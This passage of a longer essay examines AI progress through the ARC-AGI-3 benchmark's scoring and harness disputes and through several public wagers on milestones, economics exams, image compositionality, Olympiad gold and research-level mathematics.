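| 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.0625 | 5 | 0.31 |

The total is 5.06 out of a possible 15, so the AI scores about 34% even though it finished the whole game. Without the squaring, it would have scored 52%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought an AI that needed twice as many actions as a person should get less than half the credit.

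The 1.15 cap lets very efficient levels make up for weaker ones, but the designers have described it in two ways. Their formula squares it, which allows a level score of up to 132%, while their text and the current rules on ARC Prize's documentation site give a maximum of 115%. The difference matters only for strong players. An AI that took 8 actions on each of the first four levels and 20 on the last would score 96.5% by the formula and 85% by the current rules. Under either version, a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI that misses the last of five levels gets at most 66.7%.

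At launch, the scoring baseline was the second-best person's performance on each level, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median and raised the cap on April 14, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The organizers had found that one lucky early choice could decide who set the baseline, and that one poor level could spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. By their account, the changes moved scores by about half a percentage point.

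The change to a more lenient scoring rule probably explains part of the discrepancy between two published sets of launch scores. The technology site Noqta lists the original scores as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The designers' paper, revised after the change, puts Opus first with 0.50% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. A more lenient rule can't have lowered GPT-5.4's score, so the organizers must have changed something else. Every model scored below 1% in both sets.

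### Did the scoring make AI look bad?

Some critics thought the designers had set up the test to produce such low scores. One was the commentator @scaling01, whose objections appear in eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 called the contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a measure to get the result they wanted.

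The launch scores would have been low even without the squaring. To save money, the organizers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level it completes scores at least (1/5)², or 4%. The best model's total of 0.5% means that it completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight, and would have scored at most 2.5% without the squaring. The cut-off may have lowered the scores more than the squaring did. The designers call its effect negligible, which is true for the level where the model is stopped, but a model that runs out of actions on level 2 also loses its chance at the later levels, which count for more.

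The critics had a stronger case against the human baseline. "Humans score 100%" means that at least one person finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each public game. In total, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did. The baseline also leaves out anyone who got stuck on a level. From the same kind of records, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

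The organizers were open about this, and repeated that they claimed only that at least two people had beaten each game. But the slogan compared a single model with the combined successes of a panel, and some readers took it to describe a typical person. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* stated that "humans reliably score >90%". The mistake made little difference while models scored 0.5%, since the average tester still scored about a hundred times higher. It matters more for deciding when AI reached human level, because a score of about 50% would have matched the average tester.

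### From 0.5% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games barely moved in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
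| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

ARC Prize's list of results doesn't label the harness, but it gives Astra's higher score, so the October and November scores probably come from the second kind of harness too. The leading models have saturated the test, but smaller ones still score far lower. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 in November but scored only 2.6% on the games.

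### What the model could remember

At launch, the designers excluded results obtained with harnesses from the official scores because they wanted to measure the model, and they thought a score achieved with a clever harness mostly reflected its builder's skill. Chollet gave critics of the scoring the same answer. The designers had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, where it had scored zero without one. On bp35, it scored zero with or without the harness. The designers concluded that models could read the grids well and that a specially built harness did not carry over to unfamiliar games. They set up a separate community leaderboard for systems that use harnesses.

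But a model needs software, called a harness, to pass it the grids and collect its moves, and the official harness limited what the model could see of its earlier play. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On the next turn the model could see its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see no more than about 42 grids. One level of the game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so a model could have lost sight of the start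 of that level before finishing it.

Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarizes a conversation that has become too long instead of deleting the start. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted much of this. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said general settings were fair if any customer could use them, but he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He granted that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this was acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

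When GPT-6 Astra came out five weeks later, the foundation tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

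The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra made good use of these notes. In one game, which seems to have involved lengthening, shortening and rotating colored arms by clicking on controls, it invented a shorthand in which "14+=(59,11)" recorded where to click to extend the arm of color 14. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own methods for preserving reasoning and compacting the record. With it, Astra did almost equally well at every level of reasoning effort. With effort set to none, it scored 96.7%, up from 35.2% on the Standard harness. Private reasoning can hardly explain all of that gain, so a better record of the game probably mattered a great deal too.

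### A fair correction or a different test?

There is a good case that the foundation was correcting a mistake. The organizers say they try to give people and AI the same conditions, and people learning a game remember the reasons for their earlier moves. The settings contained no knowledge of the games, and OpenAI had not developed them for this test. The designers' main evidence against harnesses was that their benefits did not carry over to unfamiliar games, but the adapter worked on nearly all of the 55 semi-private games. The designers had also predicted in their paper that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside the companies' own models.

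One argument against the new condition is that the organizers had promised to give every model the same simple interface, so that differences in score would reflect differences between models. Under the new condition, each company supplies part of the test setup, and the foundation can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves. The Standard harness also tests a useful ability, deciding what to write down for later. The organizers still think a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness, which Astra did not do.

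The change also made it easy to compare the wrong scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. On the harness that gave Astra 99.9%, Sol would have scored about 30%, according to a note on the published scorecard that the commenter intenex quoted on Hacker News. The 99.9% was also the best of six results. OpenAI's draft announcement had given 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort.

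On balance, the correction was fair, at least for measuring what the models can do. The original condition already included a harness, one with a poor memory, so the organizers gave a misleading impression by reporting the results as the model's own. But the correction also changed the test, so scores from before September can't be compared with later ones without a second figure. The foundation now says it will report both conditions and label them.

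The dispute over memory casts more doubt on how much scores improved than on whether they improved. Even on the less favorable harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol had less than two months earlier. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while human testers were paid roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The runs on the Standard harness cost even more. All twelve exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit still in ARC Prize's testing policy.

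### The designers' forecasts

In February 2026, shortly before the launch, Chollet wrote that he expected models to saturate the test in "about one year". He added that scores would "go up fast" if the big companies targeted it directly. After Astra's result, he wrote that this progress had "happened about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise many people. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion quoted both posts.

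He had two possible defenses of his forecast and used neither. A score of 62.7% on the Standard harness was not saturation, and he had said the timing would depend on how hard companies aimed at the test. The foundation's report on Astra does not cover whether OpenAI had trained it on similar games. Still, this was the second time, after o3 in 2024, that a model had needed about half as long as he expected.

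Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet also brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It gives no new date, and the remarks it quotes from him are about the pace of progress.

Another prediction, about efficiency, failed more clearly. The designers had thought that an AI might need many more actions than a person even in games it solved, and that this gap would continue to separate AIs from people. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The organizers admitted that they had expected otherwise, and now describe a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as people do.

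This result is striking for anyone who shares Chollet's view of intelligence as learning efficiency. But the score counts only actions within the game, and nobody has measured how much earlier practice Astra or the testers had, so the result doesn't quite show that Astra learns more efficiently than people.

### What saturation meant

OpenAI introduced Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The foundation called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop said the evidence for calling it AGI was still lacking. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, also thought the result was impressive but did not prove AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*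 (2026), he felt vindicated by the model's symbolic notes because he had argued for years that AI needs such explicit models of the world.

The designers had not changed their position on what a high score would mean. Before the scores rose, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer they hired, told Push to Talk for its article *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturation would not mean AGI had arrived. Semafor reported in April that Chollet had said only that a rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI.

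Donkers had also said that while the test stood unsolved, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". That part of the claim has held up less well, because it treats passing as a necessary condition for general intelligence, and most of the foundation's own testers would have failed by the same standard. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge called Sol's 7.8% "scandalous" and took it as a sign that the model lacked the kind of intelligence the games require. Three weeks after that score appeared, Bigio and Sanders further weakened Donkers's claim by showing that much of the failure came from the harness, the software around the model.

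The organizers acknowledge that the games are limited to fixed rules and closed goals, and Marcus expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build its successors. Most people would also find both very hard, so a test of either would no longer fit the criterion for general intelligence that Chollet proposed after o3.

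## Three wagers of 2022 and 2023 on exams, images and benchmark scores

The ARC Prize Foundation could pay game designers and testers, but private bettors have to use whatever material is available. Three wagers of 2022 and 2023 used public benchmarks, a professor's midterm exams and five short descriptions for an image model to draw. The skeptics did badly in all three, though one bet is still open.

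### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022 a writer on LessWrong estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The writer urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds a good deal of work on AI risk, to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on the Turing test, and his fellow researcher Tamay Besiroglu thought the claim was much too strong and worried that it would lead to hasty decisions.

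Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven milestones and wagered that no more than one would happen by a deadline. They offered even stakes for a deadline of January 1, 2026. For January 1, 2030, the other side had to risk three dollars to win one. A reader called Tomás B. bet $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the later one.

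Later that year, Barnett (2022) went back over the list and explained what he thought he had got wrong.

| Milestone | Barnett in hindsight |
|---|---|
| More than 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing scores 25%, and models were on course for 90% within a few years |
| A training run that used over 10³⁰ operations or cost $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend, if it continued, would get there easily |
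| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| More than 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, with one try at each | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had believed |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed | He still thought he was right |
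| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | He had wanted a human standard, but 100,000 miles is not very far |

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if more than one milestone was reached, which made the bet riskier for them than it looks. Suppose each milestone had an independent 25% chance of being reached by the deadline. The chance of reaching at most one would then be 0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶, or 44%, which is too low for an even bet. But the milestones were not independent, because a better language model would help with several at once, and this improved the skeptics' chances somewhat.

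Several readers complained that the bet didn't test the claim it was meant to answer. Someone who thinks danger is 30% likely has no obvious reason to risk $3 to win $1, which makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 75%. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of general intelligence, so anyone who thought general intelligence might be near should find them much more likely. His argument was reasonable for the mathematics tests but less so for the robot and the Tesla, since, as one reader pointed out, an AI might rule every country on earth without being able to wash dishes. The odds weren't much of a guide to Barnett's own views either, because he expected to lose the 2030 bet and took it because the stakes were good enough.

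A person who expects a catastrophe also has little use for money that arrives after it. Some readers suggested that the skeptic should pay at once and get back a larger sum if the world survived. The economist Bryan Caplan had already made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk.

### Two early concessions

Barnett became less confident after Google's Minerva, a language model for mathematics, scored just over 50% on MATH in June 2022. He had previously relied on other people's descriptions and selected examples of the problems. He now downloaded the problems, read them properly and found that many were simple exercises. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. Barnett now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and 25% for 2030, but wrote that his main lesson was that MATH was easy.

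By November he thought he would probably lose. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said he had overestimated how long general intelligence would take and hadn't noticed that he would lose unless progress slowed sharply from existing trends. For the training milestone, the calculation he missed was simple. The computing used in the largest runs had been doubling every six months, so three and a half more years at that rate would multiply it by 128.

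GPT-4, released in March 2023, averaged 86.4% on MMLU. The bet required more than 80% in each of 57 subjects, so the average did not settle it, but readers were already telling Barnett that he had lost. One reader pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett replied that the money had to go into a single training run, and that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. He conceded on March 16 because he expected to lose and thought that even a win would probably rest on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on December 23 and gave no reason in the update to their post.

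No AI system had clearly met any of the seven milestones by either date, so the concessions were forecasts. They were good forecasts, because language models passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in 2025, before the earlier deadline. The losing side could still have disputed the MATH result, because the terms excluded models that had trained on test items, and in 2024 readers were arguing about whether this had happened.

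Barnett moved his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. One reader thought he should go further and accept the original warning about the next three to seven years, since he had offered the bet in reply to it. Barnett disagreed because he saw a large gap between high test scores and a transformed economy, with regulation and war among the possible causes of delay. His answer was reasonable, because he had come to recognize that AI would probably reach the milestones even on a fairly slow path to general intelligence, so reaching them could not be strong evidence of a fast path. But this was also the bet's main defect, since a win for Barnett's opponents would not have shown that their warning was right.

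### Caplan's midterms

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side. Bryan Caplan of George Mason University had given ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm and graded its answers a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and thought that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. This argument did not depend on how ChatGPT worked. A reader replied that anyone who always predicts failure will usually be right but will miss every important technology until it is obvious.

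Under the terms, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by January 30, 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. Barnett wins if it earns at least five A's, counting an A-minus as an A. Barnett paid the $500 stake in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may throw the exam out and substitute an earlier one. The bet is cancelled if Tabarrok excludes more than four exams.

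Two months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the exam on which ChatGPT had got a D. GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) contains the questions, Caplan's model answers, GPT-4's answers and the marks. Six of the questions were true-or-false, with 2 points for the verdict and 8 for the explanation. The other two were short essays worth 20 points each.

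GPT-4 got full marks for reporting what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued. It did worst where it had to apply the theory itself. One question was whether car mechanics' wages would rise if the government started licensing mechanics without improving their work. They would, because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics without reducing demand. GPT-4 answered that they might not, and Caplan gave it 3 points out of 10. Barnett (2023), in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, ran and graded the same exam himself. He also gave it an A, though not by a wide margin, and wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet.

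Caplan first suspected contamination, since he had published a post about the exam. Friends assured him that the model had no new training data, but he checked anyway by giving GPT-4 the midterm for a course he had never taught. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023), he wrote that "this is the real deal" after it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

Caplan wrote after the first A that base rates had "clearly failed me", but he did not concede the bet. He had expected a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. With a 50% chance of an A on each exam, an AI would get at least five A's out of six only 11% of the time, so he had thought the bet was safe. After GPT-4's result he put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, which corresponds to about a 90% chance of an A on each exam. Barnett had paid in advance, so Caplan lost nothing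 by waiting, and he noted that inflation was eroding the value of what he would have to repay. Traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning in early 2025, and he does not appear to have conceded since.

His wider view changed less than his forecast about exams. He called GPT-4 the exception that proves the rule, which leaves the rule in place for other technologies. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, about a wager on economic growth that runs to 2044, he doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon and expects it to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. He can hold this view and still change his forecast about exams, because a midterm doesn't measure economic usefulness.

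### Five pictures

The third wager concerned compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts and how they fit together. "An astronaut holding a fox" and "a fox holding an astronaut" contain the same words but describe different pictures. Early image models often included the right elements but combined them incorrectly. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate models, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a red cat sitting on a blue dog beside a purple lake while a black pig flew overhead. None of the pictures had a blue dog or a flying pig, and in two of them the cat was sitting on the pig.

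Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, met the same problem in June 2022 when he tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of it. A commenter called Vitor disagreed. He thought the failures showed that such systems had no internal model of the world, which he called "the very heart of the issue". He said truly solving the problem would be as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence, and offered to bet.

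Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, said he accepted the bet because of how a newer version of GPT-3 handled questions that Gary Marcus had used to show the limits of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Alexander tested it, it correctly answered between five and seven of the nine questions that GPT-2 had failed and, by his scoring, four and a half of the six that GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had corrected the published ones by hand. Alexander admitted that the results didn't refute Marcus, because a program could overcome every listed fault and still lack real intelligence, but he expected newer models to keep overcoming such faults.

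They agreed on $100 and five prompts, which asked for these pictures:

- stained glass: a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth
- oil painting: in a factory, a man looks at a cat that is wearing a top hat
- digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick
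- pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball

On June 1, 2025, the best available model would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts had a picture correct "in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle disagreements. Several of the prompts are hard because they ask for unusual combinations. For example, a model that has seen many pictures of people wearing lipstick will tend to put it on the astronaut.

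Allowing ten tries per prompt made the test much easier. A model that drew each scene correctly only 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of at least one success on a given prompt, and a 77% chance of winning the bet. The terms therefore tested only whether a model could sometimes combine the parts of a scene.

### A victory three years early

In September, Alexander (2022) announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had already won. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball images as successes, accepting a robot in a little hat as a farmer.

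Many readers objected, and Surge AI had ten of its raters judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly over whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none saw a farmer. Surge also had people describe the pictures without knowing the prompts. For the last picture, they described a robot and a ball, but no farmer or cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. In *Open Thread 242* (Alexander, 2022), a reply to Marcus, he maintained only that Imagen was "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough.

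Forecasters were also too optimistic, putting the chance of a win in 2023 at 90% on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022). In January 2024, Surge's founder reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) that DALL-E 3 had passed two prompts and Midjourney none. DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly nine times out of ten, but never put the bell on the llama's tail.

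On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. He was willing to call the somewhat orange basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) thought the earlier judges had been right to hold out, because the older models had succeeded partly by coincidence.

Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had changed the terms to suit the models and had declared victory, retracted it and declared it again without consulting him. Alexander apologized in *Open Thread 390* (Alexander, 2025). He reported no change in Vitor's broader opinion of AI.

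Marcus (2025), who was not a party to the bet, accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won, but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. He argued that models might have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

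Marcus was right that five prompts could not establish mastery. Alexander had said so too, and had shown GPT-4o failing on a longer prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key. The objection that the prompts may have been in the training data is weaker. Alexander found that GPT-4o did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty, and Marcus reported a success of his own, in which the model correctly drew a nightclub scene of a scientist who held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. GPT-4o seems to have been able to combine a few objects and attributes in new ways, but to have lost track of them as their number grew. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. This partial success is hard to reconcile with Vitor's idea that the early failures exposed a total lack of understanding,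 though Vitor had spoken of *truly* solving the problem, which GPT-4o had not done.

### Three kinds of judge

Public scores are less impartial than they look, because they depend on what other people choose to publish. An AI could therefore have met several of the milestones without anyone being able to prove it. Developers usually announced an average for MMLU, while the bet required a score for every subject. The Tesla milestone required Tesla to release figures that counted the mistakes its human drivers had prevented. For the robot milestone, Barnett and Besiroglu would have accepted only a report that included failure rates and timings. In a dispute, they planned to email the report's first author, who would have had a strong incentive to say that the robot qualified.

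Caplan had a conflict of interest, because every point he took off improved his chance of keeping $500. Tabarrok could discard an exam but not raise a grade. Readers also accused Caplan of grading for agreement with his politics. On the second midterm he took off 5 of 15 points partly because GPT-4 had missed what he called the real point of a universal basic income experiment, which was to convince the policy's supporters that it was misguided. Still, the arrangement worked well. Caplan published everything he graded, so others could check it, and an A from a grader who stood to lose money by giving it is more convincing than one from Barnett would have been.

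The image bet was the hardest to judge, even though everyone could look at the pictures. In late 2024 the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five, while Alexander gave three to what seem to have been the same pictures. People who know the prompt tend to see what they are looking for, particularly if they have bet money on the result. Surge's method of asking for a description first removed much of that bias with little extra work, and the bettors could have written it into the terms in 2022.

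## Bets on mathematics

A proof should be easier to judge than a picture, because it is either right or wrong and specialists usually agree on which. Bettors still had to decide what help a machine could have and how much a correct proof would show about AI progress. Most early bets were about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high school students. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each.

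### Eight percent against sixteen

In November 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about how fast AI would improve. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky thought that powerful abilities could arrive suddenly. They struggled to find a bet. Yudkowsky named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a $10 trillion training run or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. But such bets might be settled too late for anyone to learn from them.

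Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. He gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the contests. At first he had thought 2025 was completely out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking up old problems and the scores needed for a medal. Christiano had been to the Olympiad himself, and later called this a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are.

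They staked no money. Christiano proposed that the winner should get "epistemic credit", measured in bits:

credit = log₂(winner's probability for what happened ÷ loser's probability for it)

Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, if an AI won gold, and Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did. An onlooker who had trusted both men equally would favor Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1 after a gold medal, but Christiano's by only 1.1 to 1 without one. A reader thought 2 to 1 was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them and was an imperfect test of their general views.

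He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, where "transformative" means changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies he thought a gold medal was about twice as likely if such AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. To be consistent, he would also have to lower his probability to about 24% if no medal came. Few bettors are this precise, and it prevented arguments about what he had meant.

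### The $500 bet and the July 2025 results

In early 2023 a LessWrong user called Kelvin bet $500 at even odds that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2026. Michael Vassar, an entrepreneur and futurist, took the other side, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Kelvin argued that once AI could beat people at math, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. He wanted doubters to state their views beforehand, because someone who has never committed to a view can accept any result without surprise.

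Kelvin also said that if he lost, he would conclude that superintelligence was further away and that good search was much harder in mathematics than in games like Go. Some readers thought a win would show much less than he supposed. One pointed out that software can check formal proofs, so an AI could learn mathematics by practicing against the checker and still be incompetent at most real-world tasks.

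In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its proofs. The result met Kelvin's condition, and Yudkowsky won his bit.

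Shortly before the contest, when Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%, Christiano posted detailed rules there to cover unclear results. The developers had to choose their system before seeing the problems, finish within the contestants' time limits and submit a single proof for each problem. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also noticed that Yudkowsky had once written "end of 2025", while his own 8% covered only systems built before the contest; he would have given the looser version 10%. The July results satisfied both versions, and he confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

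The mathematician Terence Tao was more cautious. He pointed out that a team of students who would struggle to win bronze under normal conditions might reliably win gold if they had several days per problem, worked together, or let their team leader submit only the best of six answers. The leader could also quietly withdraw the team if it failed. Tao declined to comment on any result whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance. His objection is a good reason not to rank OpenAI's and Google's models against each other or against the student contestants. It mattered less for the bet, because Christiano had agreed beforehand to give companies the benefit of the doubt and Olympiad graders had marked one of the two entries.

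Other bets on the same contest resolved differently. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no because the public had no access to either winning model. In another market, traders argued over a team that reported a gold-level result with an existing model but had given it small hints on two problems. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* and Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* both depended on confirmation from the organizers of two AI prizes. The Polymarket contract had $1 million in trades, and its "yes" shares ended up selling for a tenth of a cent. Yudkowsky had anticipated this problem in 2021. One of the prizes, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the developer to release the AI as open source before the contest. He called that a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and limited his forecast to whether the technical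 ability existed.

### What the medal could show

The medal was weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth or abrupt. Christiano had warned in 2022 that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He believed that progress is continuous in fields where many people compete, so a surprise in theorem proving did little to test that belief.

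Progress toward the medal was also fairly gradual. Google's system had scored 28 points in 2024, a silver-medal result, though it took longer than contestants are allowed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the difficulty of the 2025 problems was unusually lopsided. On a scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and the 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The new models were more reliable, since each submitted one proof per problem and made no logical errors, but the contest had no moderately harder problems to test them on.

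Yudkowsky therefore forecast the date better, but the path to the medal looked rather like the steady progress that Christiano expected. Neither model solved the hardest problem, a combinatorics question, and Christiano had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard problems of that kind by 2025.

### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a student can find in a few hours, while research can take years and may fail. Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, thought in March 2025 that companies were greatly exaggerating what AI could do in mathematics. He expected AI to do high-quality research "probably in the next couple of decades". Tamay Besiroglu, who had bet as a skeptic on the seven milestones and conceded, now took the optimistic side.

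Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* describes a bet between Litt and Besiroglu on whether AI would be able by 2030 to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt, who bet against AI, staked $750 to Besiroglu's $250. At these odds, he needed to be at least 75% sure of winning to expect to break even.

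*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives fuller terms. The date is March 2030. The AI must do new research without detailed mathematical guidance, and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge. The budget was a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician produce such a paper.

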